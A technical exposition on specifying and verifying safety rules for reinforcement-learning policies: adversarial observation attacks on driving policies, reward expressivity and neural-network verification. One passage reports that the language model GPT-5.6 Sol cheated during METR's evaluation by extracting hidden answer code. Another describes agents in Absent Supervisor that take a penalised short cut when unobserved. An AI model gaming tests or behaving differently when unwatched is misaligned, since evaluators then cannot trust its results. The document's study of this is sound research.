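A policy can be locally robust at every step and still cause harm later. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound over many steps. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where disturbances do not build up along a trajectory.

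With continuous actions, small permitted deviations can accumulate. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m drives at 25 m/s and steers 0.02° too far to the left. The error produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.08 m/s², which no passenger would notice. If nothing corrects it, the car is almost 4 m off course after ten seconds, more than the width of a typical lane.

When actions are discrete, a policy can cause harm even where a small change in the state does not change its action. For example, the car that approaches the wall at two cells per step and fails to brake at a distance of 2 cells might keep its speed for every reading from 1 to 5 cells. A sensor error of one cell would then not change its action at 4 cells or at 2, so the policy is robust even at the step where it makes its mistake.

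To make the table of safe states robust to sensor error, the designer allows for each reading only the actions that are allowed in every safe state that could have produced it. Suppose the car is moving at speed 2 and its sensor, which may be off by one cell, reads a distance of 3 cells. At a true distance of 3 cells the car may keep its speed, but at 2 cells it must brake, so the new table allows only braking. Braking is allowed in every safe state of this model, so every reading that a safe state could produce still has an allowed action. A car that starts in a safe state and follows the new table never crashes, because each of its actions is also allowed in the true state.

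This method can leave a reading with no allowed action. If one possible state requires swerving left and another requires swerving right, the car needs a better sensor or must act earlier. The guarantee also requires sensor errors to stay within the limit. Suppose one reading in 100,000 exceeds the limit, independently of the others, and the car takes ten readings per second. Over an hour, the chance of at least one such reading is about 30 per cent.

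*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also connects single steps to whole runs, but for return. It derives a limit on disturbances over a run of T steps and divides it into a limit for each step. Such a guarantee bounds the loss of reward, so it rules out a particular harm only if that harm would reduce the reward enough.

### Driving with disturbed observations

A policy can do well in ordinary tests without being robust. Li and colleagues prove that estimated action values can be accurate on average even when almost every state is close to one where they are misleading. For example, a policy that chooses wrongly in a 1 cm strip once every metre along a road is wrong in only 1 per cent of states, but no state is more than half a metre from an error. In Li and colleagues' own example, keeping the maximum error in the action values small, rather than just the average error, prevents this.

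*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much damage an adversary can do by looking for such errors. In its simulation, a car turns left across traffic. The car's policy receives 26 numbers describing the motion of the car and the six nearest vehicles, and chooses an acceleration. In a run of at most 30 steps, the adversary can disturb the input at up to five steps, changing each number by at most ε. The adversary learns when to attack and which acceleration to aim for, and a search then finds a disturbance that pushes the policy towards that acceleration.

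Their own method, CARRL, trains the policy against this adversary and limits the average difference between its choices for clean and disturbed inputs. The table compares it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SAC-Lag, which includes a safety constraint. Wei and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested it in 500 runs per seed:

| Method | Success without attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Average speed without attack |
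|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 13.0 m/s |
| SAC-Lag | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% | 12.7 m/s |
| CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% | 11.0 m/s |

PPO's perfect score without attacks did not predict its collapse under attack. CARRL did much better, but it drove about 15 per cent more slowly than PPO, so some of its advantage may come from caution rather than steadier choices. CARRL limits changes only on average over the attacked inputs seen in training, which doesn't prove that the policy is locally robust at any particular state.

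Random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack, because it rarely produces the worst disturbance. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random disturbances of size 0.05 never shifted one driving policy's actions by more than 0.15, but sometimes shifted another's by more than 0.2. These figures correspond to the definition with a bounded change δ, but they cover only the sampled disturbances.

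Even random noise can cause many violations. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) replayed recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a simulator and added Gaussian noise to the lidar readings, with 500 scenarios for each noise level. A collision added 2 to a policy's cost, as did leaving the road. For a policy trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that limits expected cost, the average cost rose from about 2 without noise to over 10, even at fairly low noise levels. For a version that also received a prediction of how soon the next violation would occur, the average cost stayed below 3 at every level tested.

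The second policy's actions also varied less under strong noise, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya offer as an explanation for its lower cost. But the policy was more conservative, and without noise it reached its destination in 82 per cent of scenarios, compared with 88 per cent for the original. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no finite ε covers every possible reading.

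## Defining goodness by performance instead

Most of the rules so far concern safety, but Serrano and Warren also let a designer forbid actions because they perform badly. The designer then has to decide how well a good policy must perform. The policy might have to be optimal, lose at most a small amount at each step, or reach a minimum return. A set of state-action pairs can express optimality and a limit on the loss at each step, but usually cannot express a minimum return.

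### Optimal actions as an allowed set

Let V*(s) be the highest value of Q* in the row for state s, which is the best expected return from s. To define goodness as optimality, the designer allows only the actions that achieve this value:

U(s) = {a : Q*(s, a) = V*(s)}.

In a finite model with γ below 1, the good policies are then exactly those that are optimal from every state, because taking an action with a Q* below the state's maximum lowers the expected return even if every later action is optimal. For the toy car, the set contains five pairs and allows the three optimal policies.

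Skalse and Abate prove the converse. For any allowed set in which every U(s) contains at least one action, the reward can be set to 0 for allowed pairs and −1 for forbidden ones. A good policy then has a return of 0 from every state, which is the maximum. A policy that might choose a forbidden action in s has a negative expected return from s, so the good policies are exactly the ones that are optimal from every state. For the rule against sharp turns on a clear road, this reward makes all 18 good policies of the toy car optimal.

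The argument does not use the transition probabilities, so the same reward works in any environment with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues show that for some other sets of policies, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them.

The condition that every U(s) is non-empty is necessary. Suppose the designer shades the whole *wrecked* row and nothing else. No policy is good, but the 0/−1 reward still has optimal policies. Each step in the wreck has reward −1, so the return from there is −5 with γ = 0.8, and the optimal policies avoid it. These are the same six policies the designer got earlier by shading the three cells that can lead to the wreck. Maximising return takes later penalties into account, whereas the test for forbidden pairs applies to each choice separately.

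The equivalence also depends on the start states. Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected return over a distribution of start states, so the equivalence holds in general only if every state has some chance of being the start. Otherwise, a policy that chooses forbidden actions only in states it never reaches can also be optimal under the 0/−1 reward.

The equivalence also doesn't cover how the reward ranks bad policies. If the designer forbids the three pairs that can lead to the wreck, a car that always keeps straight has a return of −0.5 from a clear road, and a car that always turns sharply has −1.7. The reward ranks the first car higher, although both policies are bad under the definition. Skalse and Abate consider such rankings more important than the set of optimal policies, because a learning algorithm often can't find an optimal policy in a complex environment.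 The designer then has to choose among imperfect ones.

### Small losses at each step

Optimality is a strict standard. If two medical treatments have values of 10 and 9.99, only the first is allowed. A designer can relax the standard by allowing every action whose Q* is within ε of the best:

U(s) = {a : Q*(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − ε}.

A policy that obeys this rule can lose up to ε at every step, and the losses add up. To find the limit on the total, let D be the policy's largest loss of return from any state, compared with an optimal policy. Suppose the policy starts in s. Its first action costs at most ε, even if optimal behaviour follows. From the next state it loses at most D, and discounting multiplies that loss by γ. This holds for every starting state, so

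D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the policy loses at most 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of 10 is moderate. The bound depends strongly on γ. With γ = 0.999 and the same ε, it is 100. A designer who wants to lose no more than L in total can set ε = (1 − γ)L.

The toy car can reach this limit. Subtracting each entry of the Q* table from the best entry in its row gives the cost of taking an action once and behaving optimally afterwards:

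| Cost of one action | Keep straight | Brake | Turn sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| blocked | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| wrecked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ε = 5 and γ = 0.8, the total loss is at most 25. A car that always brakes on a clear road loses 5 at every step, which adds up to 5 + 4 + 3.2 + … = 25 after discounting. This reduces its return from 25 to 0, so a policy can have a return of 0 even if all its actions are nearly optimal.

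The table also shows why a limit on lost return is a poor substitute for a safety rule. Braking on a clear road and turning sharply before an obstacle each reduce the return by 5, so no choice of ε allows one and forbids the other. Braking wastes a step, but the sharp turn wrecks the car one time in four. A policy that keeps straight on clear roads and turns sharply at every obstacle has a return of 21.4 from a clear road, about 86 per cent of the optimum, even though it wrecks the car after 20 steps on average. The return falls so little largely because discounting gives little weight to the rewards the car would have earned after 20 steps.

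Every policy that obeys the rule keeps its total loss within the limit, but so do some policies that break it. The car that turns sharply on a clear road one time in a hundred loses only about 0.6 of its return, but the turn itself loses 15. To admit this policy, the designer would have to set ε to at least 15, which would also admit a car that turns sharply every time.

In large problems, the designer has only estimates of Q*. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the action that looks best can be up to 2e worse than the best one, because its estimate may be e too high and the best action's estimate e too low. The limit on the total loss becomes (ε + 2e) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 0.05, even a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate may lose 10.

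### A minimum return

A designer may not care where a policy loses return, as long as its total is high enough. Suppose a shuttle bus alternates between an eastbound leg and a westbound leg. On each leg it can take the direct road, for a reward of 1, or a detour, for a reward of 0. It starts eastbound, and γ is 0.9. The four deterministic policies have these returns:

| Eastbound | Westbound | Return |
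|---|---|---|
| direct | direct | 10 |
| direct | detour | 5.3 |
| detour | direct | 4.7 |
| detour | detour | 0 |

The operator requires a return of at least 4, so a good policy can take a detour on either leg but not on both. Three of the four policies are good. Together they use all four state-action pairs, so any set of allowed pairs that permits all three also permits the policy with two detours.

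Abel and colleagues use a case of this form to distinguish two ways a reward can realise a set of acceptable policies. In an "equal" realisation, the acceptable policies are exactly the optimal ones, meaning those with the highest return from the start state. In a "range" realisation, the acceptable policies may have different returns, but each must have a higher return than every unacceptable policy. The bus rewards are a range realisation of the three good policies. No equal realisation exists, because if both policies with a single detour are optimal, so is the policy with detours on both legs.

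A minimum return can therefore describe some, but not all, of the sets of policies that no allowed set of pairs can describe. Suppose the operator wants the bus to make exactly one detour per round trip, to serve a village that it can reach from either leg. The two acceptable policies together use each of the four state-action pairs once, and so do the two unacceptable policies. Whatever the rewards, the returns of the acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both of the others.

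To find out whether a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues calculate how often each policy is expected to visit each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair, so requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear programming solver then either finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. The only comparisons needed are between acceptable policies and unacceptable ones that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state.

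They applied this method to randomly chosen sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, using 200 sets per setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. Range realisations existed clearly more often than equal realisations.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses several rewards instead of one. Each reward has a minimum return, and a policy is acceptable only if it reaches all the minimums. Two rewards are enough for the bus that should make exactly one detour. The first gives 1 for each detour and requires a return of at least 2, and the second gives −1 and requires at least −8, so the discounted number of detours must be between 2 and 8. This number is 0 for the policy without detours, 4.7 or 5.3 for the policies with one, and 10 for the policy with two.

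Miura proves that enough rewards, each with a minimum return, can describe any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as any two policies that choose every state-action pair equally often are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. This condition excludes sets that depend on choices in states the policies never visit. The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it chooses each state-action pair. A reward with a minimum return is a flat cut through this space that keeps the points on one side. Every deterministic policy is at a corner of the region of possible points, so a separate cut can remove each unacceptable policy without removing any acceptable one. A single cut is enough exactly when no weighted average of acceptable points is also a weighted average of unacceptable ones.

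The proof may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. With 100 states and three actions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ deterministic policies, so the guarantee has little practical use unless a few rewards, with their minimums, rule out most of the unacceptable ones. Miura gives no algorithm for finding such rewards. The result also covers only deterministic policies. If a coin toss decides whether the bus makes a detour on each leg, the expected discounted number of detours is 5, which meets both minimums, but on average half of the round trips have either no detour or two.

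### What each standard needs and misses

Unlike a safety rule, a standard based on performance needs a reward function, and calculating returns also requires the transition probabilities. If either changes, the designer has to recalculate which actions or policies are good.

A safety rule stays the same, which can also be a disadvantage. Suppose the road is wet, and braking before an obstacle now wrecks the toy car half the time, while turning sharply wrecks it only one time in four. Turning sharply is then optimal, so a new table of Q* would allow it and exclude braking. The safety table from the dry road still requires the car to brake, even though braking is now more dangerous.

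Safety rules also admit the toy car that always brakes. Any minimum return above 0 excludes it, and so does capping the loss per step at a value below 5.

Performance standards have the opposite weakness, because a policy can earn a high return by doing something that the reward fails to penalise. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, provides a way to measure this problem. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers actually want. "Performance" here therefore differs from return.

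Serrano and Warren ran one of their experiments in Absent Supervisor, an environment where a short cut to the goal carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden function penalizes the short cut whether or not the supervisor is there, so an agent that takes it whenever the supervisor is away gets the highest return but a poor hidden score. A set of state-action pairs can fix this by forbidding the move into the short cut in both cases, but the designer has to notice the omission first. The test environments are useful because their designers already know what the reward leaves out.

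A reward may also fail to produce the caution a designer wants, even if it penalises the right outcome. Abel and colleagues used a small grid with a goal worth 1 and a fire worth −1, in which 35 per cent of moves slip sideways. They chose two extremely cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, these policies never move in a direction that could take the agent into it, and they rely on slips to make progress. The researchers calculated a reward for which these two policies are optimal, and a standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of them. With the usual rewards for the goal and the fire, the learned policies continued to differ slightly from both, on average over 50 runs.

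Evaluators sometimes need a rule about actions before they can score a policy. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code showing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

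The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| count as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| leave out | 71 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, so the confidence interval for the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although only the rule for judging the model's behaviour differs between them.

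METR's rule resembles a forbidden set, since it rejects certain ways of completing a task regardless of the result. But evaluators can't realistically list every exploit in advance, and some exploits consist of several steps that look harmless individually. Evaluators therefore have to judge whole attempts, and they may miss some cheating.

Expected return also hides risk, because it averages good and bad outcomes. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has a higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the first. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no new reward function can transform the returns of all possible runs as the standard formulas for risk aversion require. The designer can instead forbid the risky action. If the risk is acceptable once the policy has earned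 enough, the state has to include the reward earned so far.

### The highest return among good policies

A designer who cares about both a rule and performance can look for the good policy with the highest return. To find it, the designer solves the Bellman optimality equation but takes the maximum in each state only over the allowed actions. Because a good policy's choice of action in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states, a single good policy achieves the highest return of any good policy from every state.

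The rule does not lower the best possible return if every state has an action that is both optimal and allowed. This holds for the toy car with the three forbidden pairs, where the best good policy has a return of 25 from a clear road. In the example where a sharp turn on a clear road has a reward of 20, the rule lowers the best return from about 33 to 25. If the designer also required a return of at least 30 there, no policy would satisfy both requirements.

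The best good policies are also defined by a set of state-action pairs, which contains the best allowed actions in each state. A single reward can therefore make exactly these policies optimal. In the example, the designer can make keeping straight better than turning sharply by subtracting any amount greater than 5 from the reward of 20 for the sharp turn. Subtracting exactly 5 would make the two equally good.

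A single reward can therefore pick out the best good policies, but it generally can't rank all policies by a rule combined with performance. Skalse and Abate study a ranking based on two returns and a threshold. One return measures compliance with a constraint, and the other measures performance. Policies that reach the compliance threshold rank above all others and are ordered among themselves by performance. The others are ordered by compliance.

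They prove that no single reward reproduces this ranking unless both returns rank all policies the same way, every policy reaches the threshold, or no policy exceeds it. This is because any single reward that reproduces a ranking based on several returns must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards. A weighted sum trades compliance against performance at a fixed rate, whereas the threshold ranking depends only on compliance below the threshold and only on performance above it.

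An absolute ban needs a separate argument. If compliance is the return from the 0/−1 reward and the threshold is 0, good policies reach the threshold but no policy exceeds it. This is one of the special cases, and Skalse and Abate set it aside because they say no policy then satisfies the constraint. That is true only if the threshold is higher than every policy's return. Under an absolute ban, good policies satisfy the constraint by reaching the threshold, and they still have to be ranked by performance.

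The toy car example shows that a single reward fails here too. Suppose the designer keeps the original rewards but subtracts a penalty P for each sharp turn on a clear road. One car always brakes, so it obeys the rule and has a return of 0. Another follows the optimal policy, except that on a clear road it turns sharply with probability q. The second car breaks the rule, so it should rank below the first, which requires P to be greater than 6(1 − q)/q. That is 594 for q = 0.01 and 5,994 for q = 0.001. For any P, a car with a small enough q ranks above the car that always brakes.

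No other reward avoids this problem, because a slight change in q changes a policy's return only slightly. If a reward ranks the optimal car above the stationary one, it must also rank the stationary car below one that very rarely turns sharply.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) identifies five conditions that preferences must satisfy for a reward based only on the latest step to represent them. Preferences that include an absolute ban fail one of these conditions, continuity. Suppose a fast legal journey is better than a slow legal one, and both are better than a journey with a violation. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast journey and the journey with a violation to be exactly as good as the slow journey. Under an absolute ban, a gamble with any chance of a violation is worse than the slow journey. A gamble with no chance of a violation is just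 the fast journey, which is better than the slow one, so no gamble is equally good.

Designers probably do not want such a ranking in full, because it puts a car that never moves above one that makes a single sharp turn in a million steps on a clear road. For a minor fault like this, a designer would probably prefer the second car and should accept a finite penalty or a limit on how often the fault occurs. An absolute ban makes more sense when one violation would be a disaster and some good policy achieves a useful return. The designer can then reject every policy that breaks the rule and compare the rest by return, without combining the two standards into one number.

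## Checking a trained policy against the rule

Training by reward does not show whether a policy obeys a rule, so the designer has to check the trained policy by looking for a state s where (s, π(s)) lies in the forbidden set B. If no such state exists, the policy is good. Any such state is a counterexample that shows where the policy goes wrong.

With finitely many states, a program can run the policy in every state that has a forbidden action. Serrano and Warren did this in two grid worlds with only a few forbidden moves. With continuous states, a tester can only run the policy on a sample of them. If 10,000 random states contain no counterexample, counterexamples could still make up about 0.03 per cent of the region. Manganaris and colleagues call this kind of search falsification and note that it can find faults but cannot guarantee that there are none. A solver treats the network as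 a formula and can draw conclusions about every state in a region at once.

### Introspection oracles

Serrano and Warren define an introspection oracle for a policy π as a function that takes a set of state-action pairs and returns either a state or the error symbol ⊥. If it returns a state s, then (s, π(s)) must be in the set. Given the set B, it can therefore return only counterexamples or ⊥. A designer can also give the oracle a set of especially good pairs to find states in which the policy does well.

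Under the definition, an oracle may return ⊥ even when a counterexample exists. Even a function that always returns ⊥ qualifies, so Serrano and Warren call an oracle non-trivial only if it returns a state for at least one set. They interpret ⊥ as a failure to find a suitable state in a reasonable time, so it is not evidence that the policy is good.

The solver, dReal, gives more information than the definition requires. A query can end with a counterexample, a proof that none exists in the region, or a timeout. In the search for states where the moon lander steers away from its landing zone, the networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each query had a ten-second limit. For agents trained in the ordinary way, 68.1 per cent of queries ended with a counterexample, 6.3 per cent with a proof and 25.6 per cent with a timeout. With a different selection of sets, the figures for ordinary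 training were 1.4, 83.3 and 15.3 per cent. Such percentages therefore depend heavily on which sets the designer chooses to check.

### What an answer from dReal proves

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives the theory behind dReal. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines, so dReal solves a slightly easier problem. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver either proves that the formula has no solution or reports that a relaxed version has one. The relaxed version replaces each condition, written as an equation f(x) = 0, with |f(x)| ≤ δ.

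For example, x² + 0.0001 = 0 has no real solution, but with δ = 0.001, the relaxed condition |x² + 0.0001| ≤ 0.001 holds at x = 0. Both answers are therefore correct, and the solver may give either.

If every variable has a bounded range, an algorithm can always answer the easier question. Gao and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that evaluates the formula's functions at every point of a grid. The grid is so fine that no function changes by more than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. If the conditions nearly hold at some grid point, the relaxed formula has a solution. Otherwise the original formula has none, because the conditions would nearly hold at a grid point close to any solution. Practical solvers avoid most of this work by ruling out whole ranges of values at once.

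If dReal reports that no counterexample exists, it has proved this for the original formula, but a counterexample it reports may satisfy only the relaxed formula. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also writes out a proof that other software can check. If running the network shows that a counterexample is spurious, the question remains open, because another state in the region could still be a real counterexample. Serrano and Warren treat this case as ⊥. The designer can try again with a smaller δ or a smaller region.

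A spurious counterexample can still be useful. Gao and colleagues argue that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny numerical change would make it unsafe. For a policy that picks the highest-scoring action, a spurious counterexample can mean that a forbidden action scored almost as high as the chosen one.

### A steering policy with two neurons

Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s on a clear straight road, where the rule against sharp turns limits steering to 0.51°. Let o be the car's offset from the centre of its lane in metres, with offsets to the right positive. The policy steers

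π(o) = 6·max(0, o − 0.2) − 6·max(0, −o − 0.2)

degrees, where positive angles turn the car left. It ignores offsets of up to 0.2 m and steers back towards the centre from larger ones. This is a small neural network with two hidden neurons of a common type, the ReLU, which turns an input z into max(0, z).

To check all offsets of up to 0.25 m, one can carry an interval through the network:

1. The offset o lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so the inputs o − 0.2 and −o − 0.2 both lie between −0.45 and 0.05.
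2. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.05.
3. Multiplied by 6, each output lies between 0 and 0.3.
4. The difference between the two lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

The policy therefore never steers by more than 0.3° in this range. These four steps prove that it obeys the rule at infinitely many offsets, without running it on any of them.

For offsets of up to 0.5 m, the same steps give bounds of −1.8° and 1.8°. These bounds alone do not prove a violation, because they can be wider than the range of angles the policy actually outputs. Running the policy at o = 0.5 shows that it does steer by 1.8°, which produces a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s², so this offset is a counterexample. The policy breaks the rule whenever the offset exceeds 0.285 m on either side, or over 0.215/0.5 = 43 per cent of the range.

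### Bound propagation and exact solvers

Interval bounds can be too loose because they are computed separately for neurons that share an input. For example, a policy might steer 2·max(0, o) − 2·max(0, o − 0.2) degrees for offsets o from 0 to 0.5 m. Its angle rises to 0.4° at 0.2 m and then stays there, so the policy always obeys the rule. But the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.6, so the interval bounds on the angle are −0.6° and 1°. The upper bound combines the first term at o = 0.5 with the second at o = 0.2 or below, although o cannot have both values.

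Splitting the range and bounding each piece separately, a method called branch and bound, solves this problem. From 0 to 0.25 m, the upper bound is 0.5°, which is just low enough. From 0.25 to 0.5 m, it is 0.9°, so the checker splits that half again, and needs eight pieces before every bound falls below 0.51°.

A better method keeps each bound as a linear expression in o. Since max(0, o − 0.2) is never less than o − 0.2, the angle is at most 2o − 2(o − 0.2) = 0.4° throughout the range. The o terms cancel, so the checker needs no splits. In larger networks these linear bounds are also inexact, so tools combine them with splitting.

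Exact solvers for ReLU networks work through cases. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the solver has fixed which neurons are on, the policy is linear and easy to check. The first policy has three possible cases, because its two neurons can't both be on. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about two million for 21 neurons. Solvers rule out many cases together, for example when bounds show that a neuron is off throughout the region.

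In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. No known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case, although checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. In a 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues found that many tools performed similarly on one property of ACAS Xu, a standard test based on aircraft collision avoidance. On networks trained by reinforcement learning, however, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Marzari and colleagues still recommend exact solvers for debugging, where the designer wants a concrete counterexample.

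### Saying which outputs are unsafe

Most verifiers take a region X of states and a set Y of network outputs, and search for a state in X whose output lies in Y. To find counterexamples, the designer has to define Y as the set of unsafe outputs. It is easy to enter the safe outputs by mistake.

The survey defines Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but in its example of a robot that must not drive into an obstacle, Y contains the safe ones. The robot gives scores y₀, y₁ and y₂ to going forward, left and right, and takes the action with the highest score. The example sets Y to max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which holds exactly when the robot turns. A check using this Y would report a violation for a robot that turns correctly and pass one that always drives into the obstacle. The unsafe outputs are those with y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂), if the designer counts ties as unsafe.

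In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) express a similar rule by requiring y₀ to be less than both y₁ and y₂. The inequality has the right direction, but the requirement is too strict. If the scores are 4 for forward, 5 for left and 3 for right, the robot turns left, as it should, but fails the requirement because forward scores higher than right. Designers can catch both kinds of mistake by first testing the formula on simple cases with known answers.

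Under the survey's second definition, a policy violates the rule only if the bounds on the network's output lie entirely inside Y. Such bounds prove that every state in X is a counterexample, but a single counterexample is enough to make a policy bad. For offsets of up to 0.5 m, the bounds of the first steering policy run from −1.8° to 1.8° and include many allowed angles, so the policy doesn't count as a violation, even though o = 0.5 is a counterexample. Bounds that lie entirely outside Y prove that the policy obeys the rule in X. If the bounds only partly overlap Y, the checker has to split the region or try individual states.

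Using a fixed set Y also means treating the same actions as forbidden throughout X, but the steering limit falls from 0.80° at 20 m/s to 0.51° at 25 m/s. A designer who uses 0.51° for the whole range can trust a proof, but may get false alarms at lower speeds. Serrano and Warren avoid this by writing their queries as formulas about the state and the action together.

### Computing the whole violating region

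*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a counterexample alone gives little information about how often a network errs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define the violation rate as the share of inputs in a region that violate the property. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in the region violates the property and whether any satisfies it. The rate is 0 per cent if no input violates the property and 100 per cent if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each part.

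For the first steering policy and offsets of up to 0.5 m, five rounds of halving prove that 37.5 per cent of the range violates the rule and 56.25 per cent obeys it. Only two pieces remain undecided, one on each side, at around 0.285 m. Checking this policy is easy because the boundary between good and bad offsets consists of two points. With more variables, the boundary is a surface that can pass through many boxes. For example, the moon lander's state has six continuous variables, and if each is divided into 32 intervals, a single flat boundary can cross 32⁵, or about 34 million, boxes.

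Marzari and Corsi prove that counting violations is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Their proof uses the networks that Katz and colleagues built from logical formulas. Each solution of a formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast way to count violations would also be a fast way to count solutions.

Approximate methods give up part of the region to save time. *PREMAP* (2024) uses linear bounds to approximate the region with polytopes (shapes with flat sides). Its inner approximation leaves out some of the region, but every point it includes is proven to belong there.

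RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, allows a small error as well:

1. Run the network on random inputs and record which of them violate the property.
2. Train a set of decision trees on the results. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes in which every recorded input is a violation.
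4. Unless a box already contains enough recorded inputs, draw n new ones from it, and discard the box if any of them is not a violation.

The required number of random inputs is n = ln δ / ln R, where R is the minimum share of the box that should be violations and δ is the accepted chance of error (not the δ used in dReal). For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, n rounds up to 688. If less than 99 per cent of a box were violations, the chance that 688 random inputs would all be violations would be below one in a thousand.

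The 2026 survey compares these methods and ε-ProVe, an earlier probabilistic method, on four tasks. The table gives running times, with the share of the region found in brackets:

| Method | VCAS | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Dubins rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6,352 s (100%) | – | – | – |
| PREMAP | 12.8 s (90.8%) | 32.4 s (75.5%) | 85.4 s (75.1%) | 656 s (78.7%) |
| ε-ProVe | 0.65 s (90.5%) | 2 s (76.5%) | 12.2 s (76.5%) | 260 s (85.0%) |
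| RF-ProVe | 0.3 s (90.5%) | 4.5 s (76.8%) | 59 s (75.6%) | 66 s (90.1%) |

PREMAP reports no false violations. Up to 0.5 per cent of the region reported by the two probabilistic methods is wrong. RF-ProVe is the fastest on VCAS and Dubins rejoin, and ε-ProVe is the fastest on the other two tasks. None of the approximate methods shows that the part of the region it missed is harmless, so a designer who wants to know whether a policy is good still needs a proof that no counterexample exists.

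VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes it as nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network scores nine possible advisories from four inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft and the time to their closest approach. According to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), the networks in the comparison each have a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. The exact calculation took almost two hours even for networks this small, which suggests that it would scale poorly to larger ones.

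The survey calls the computed regions unsafe, but that label is probably wrong for VCAS. The 2023 paper computed the region in which the first advisory scores at least as high as the other eight. The exact method took 6,349 seconds on the first network. The close match suggests that the survey's figures come from the same test. If so, they measure how fast the methods compute a region, not how often VCAS gives dangerous advice.

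### Policies with memory

All these methods assume that the policy's action depends only on its current input. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen. It may avoid an obstacle after one history and hit it after another, even with the same current observation. A checker has to consider every hidden state that a real history could produce, which excludes most combinations of numbers.

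Marzari and Marchesini (2026) present RNN-ProVe in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They record which hidden states occur in which situations during training, then train a classifier to recognise feasible ones. Next, they draw random hidden states, keep those the classifier accepts and count how often the policy chooses a forbidden action. They tested the method on robots that had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The baseline uses the same kind of classifier but computes the share of violations with linear bounds instead of sampling. For the smallest grid, the table gives the baseline's result with an exact feasibility test.

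| Grid | Baseline | Random hidden states, unfiltered | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 23.87% | 1.42% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% |
| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% |

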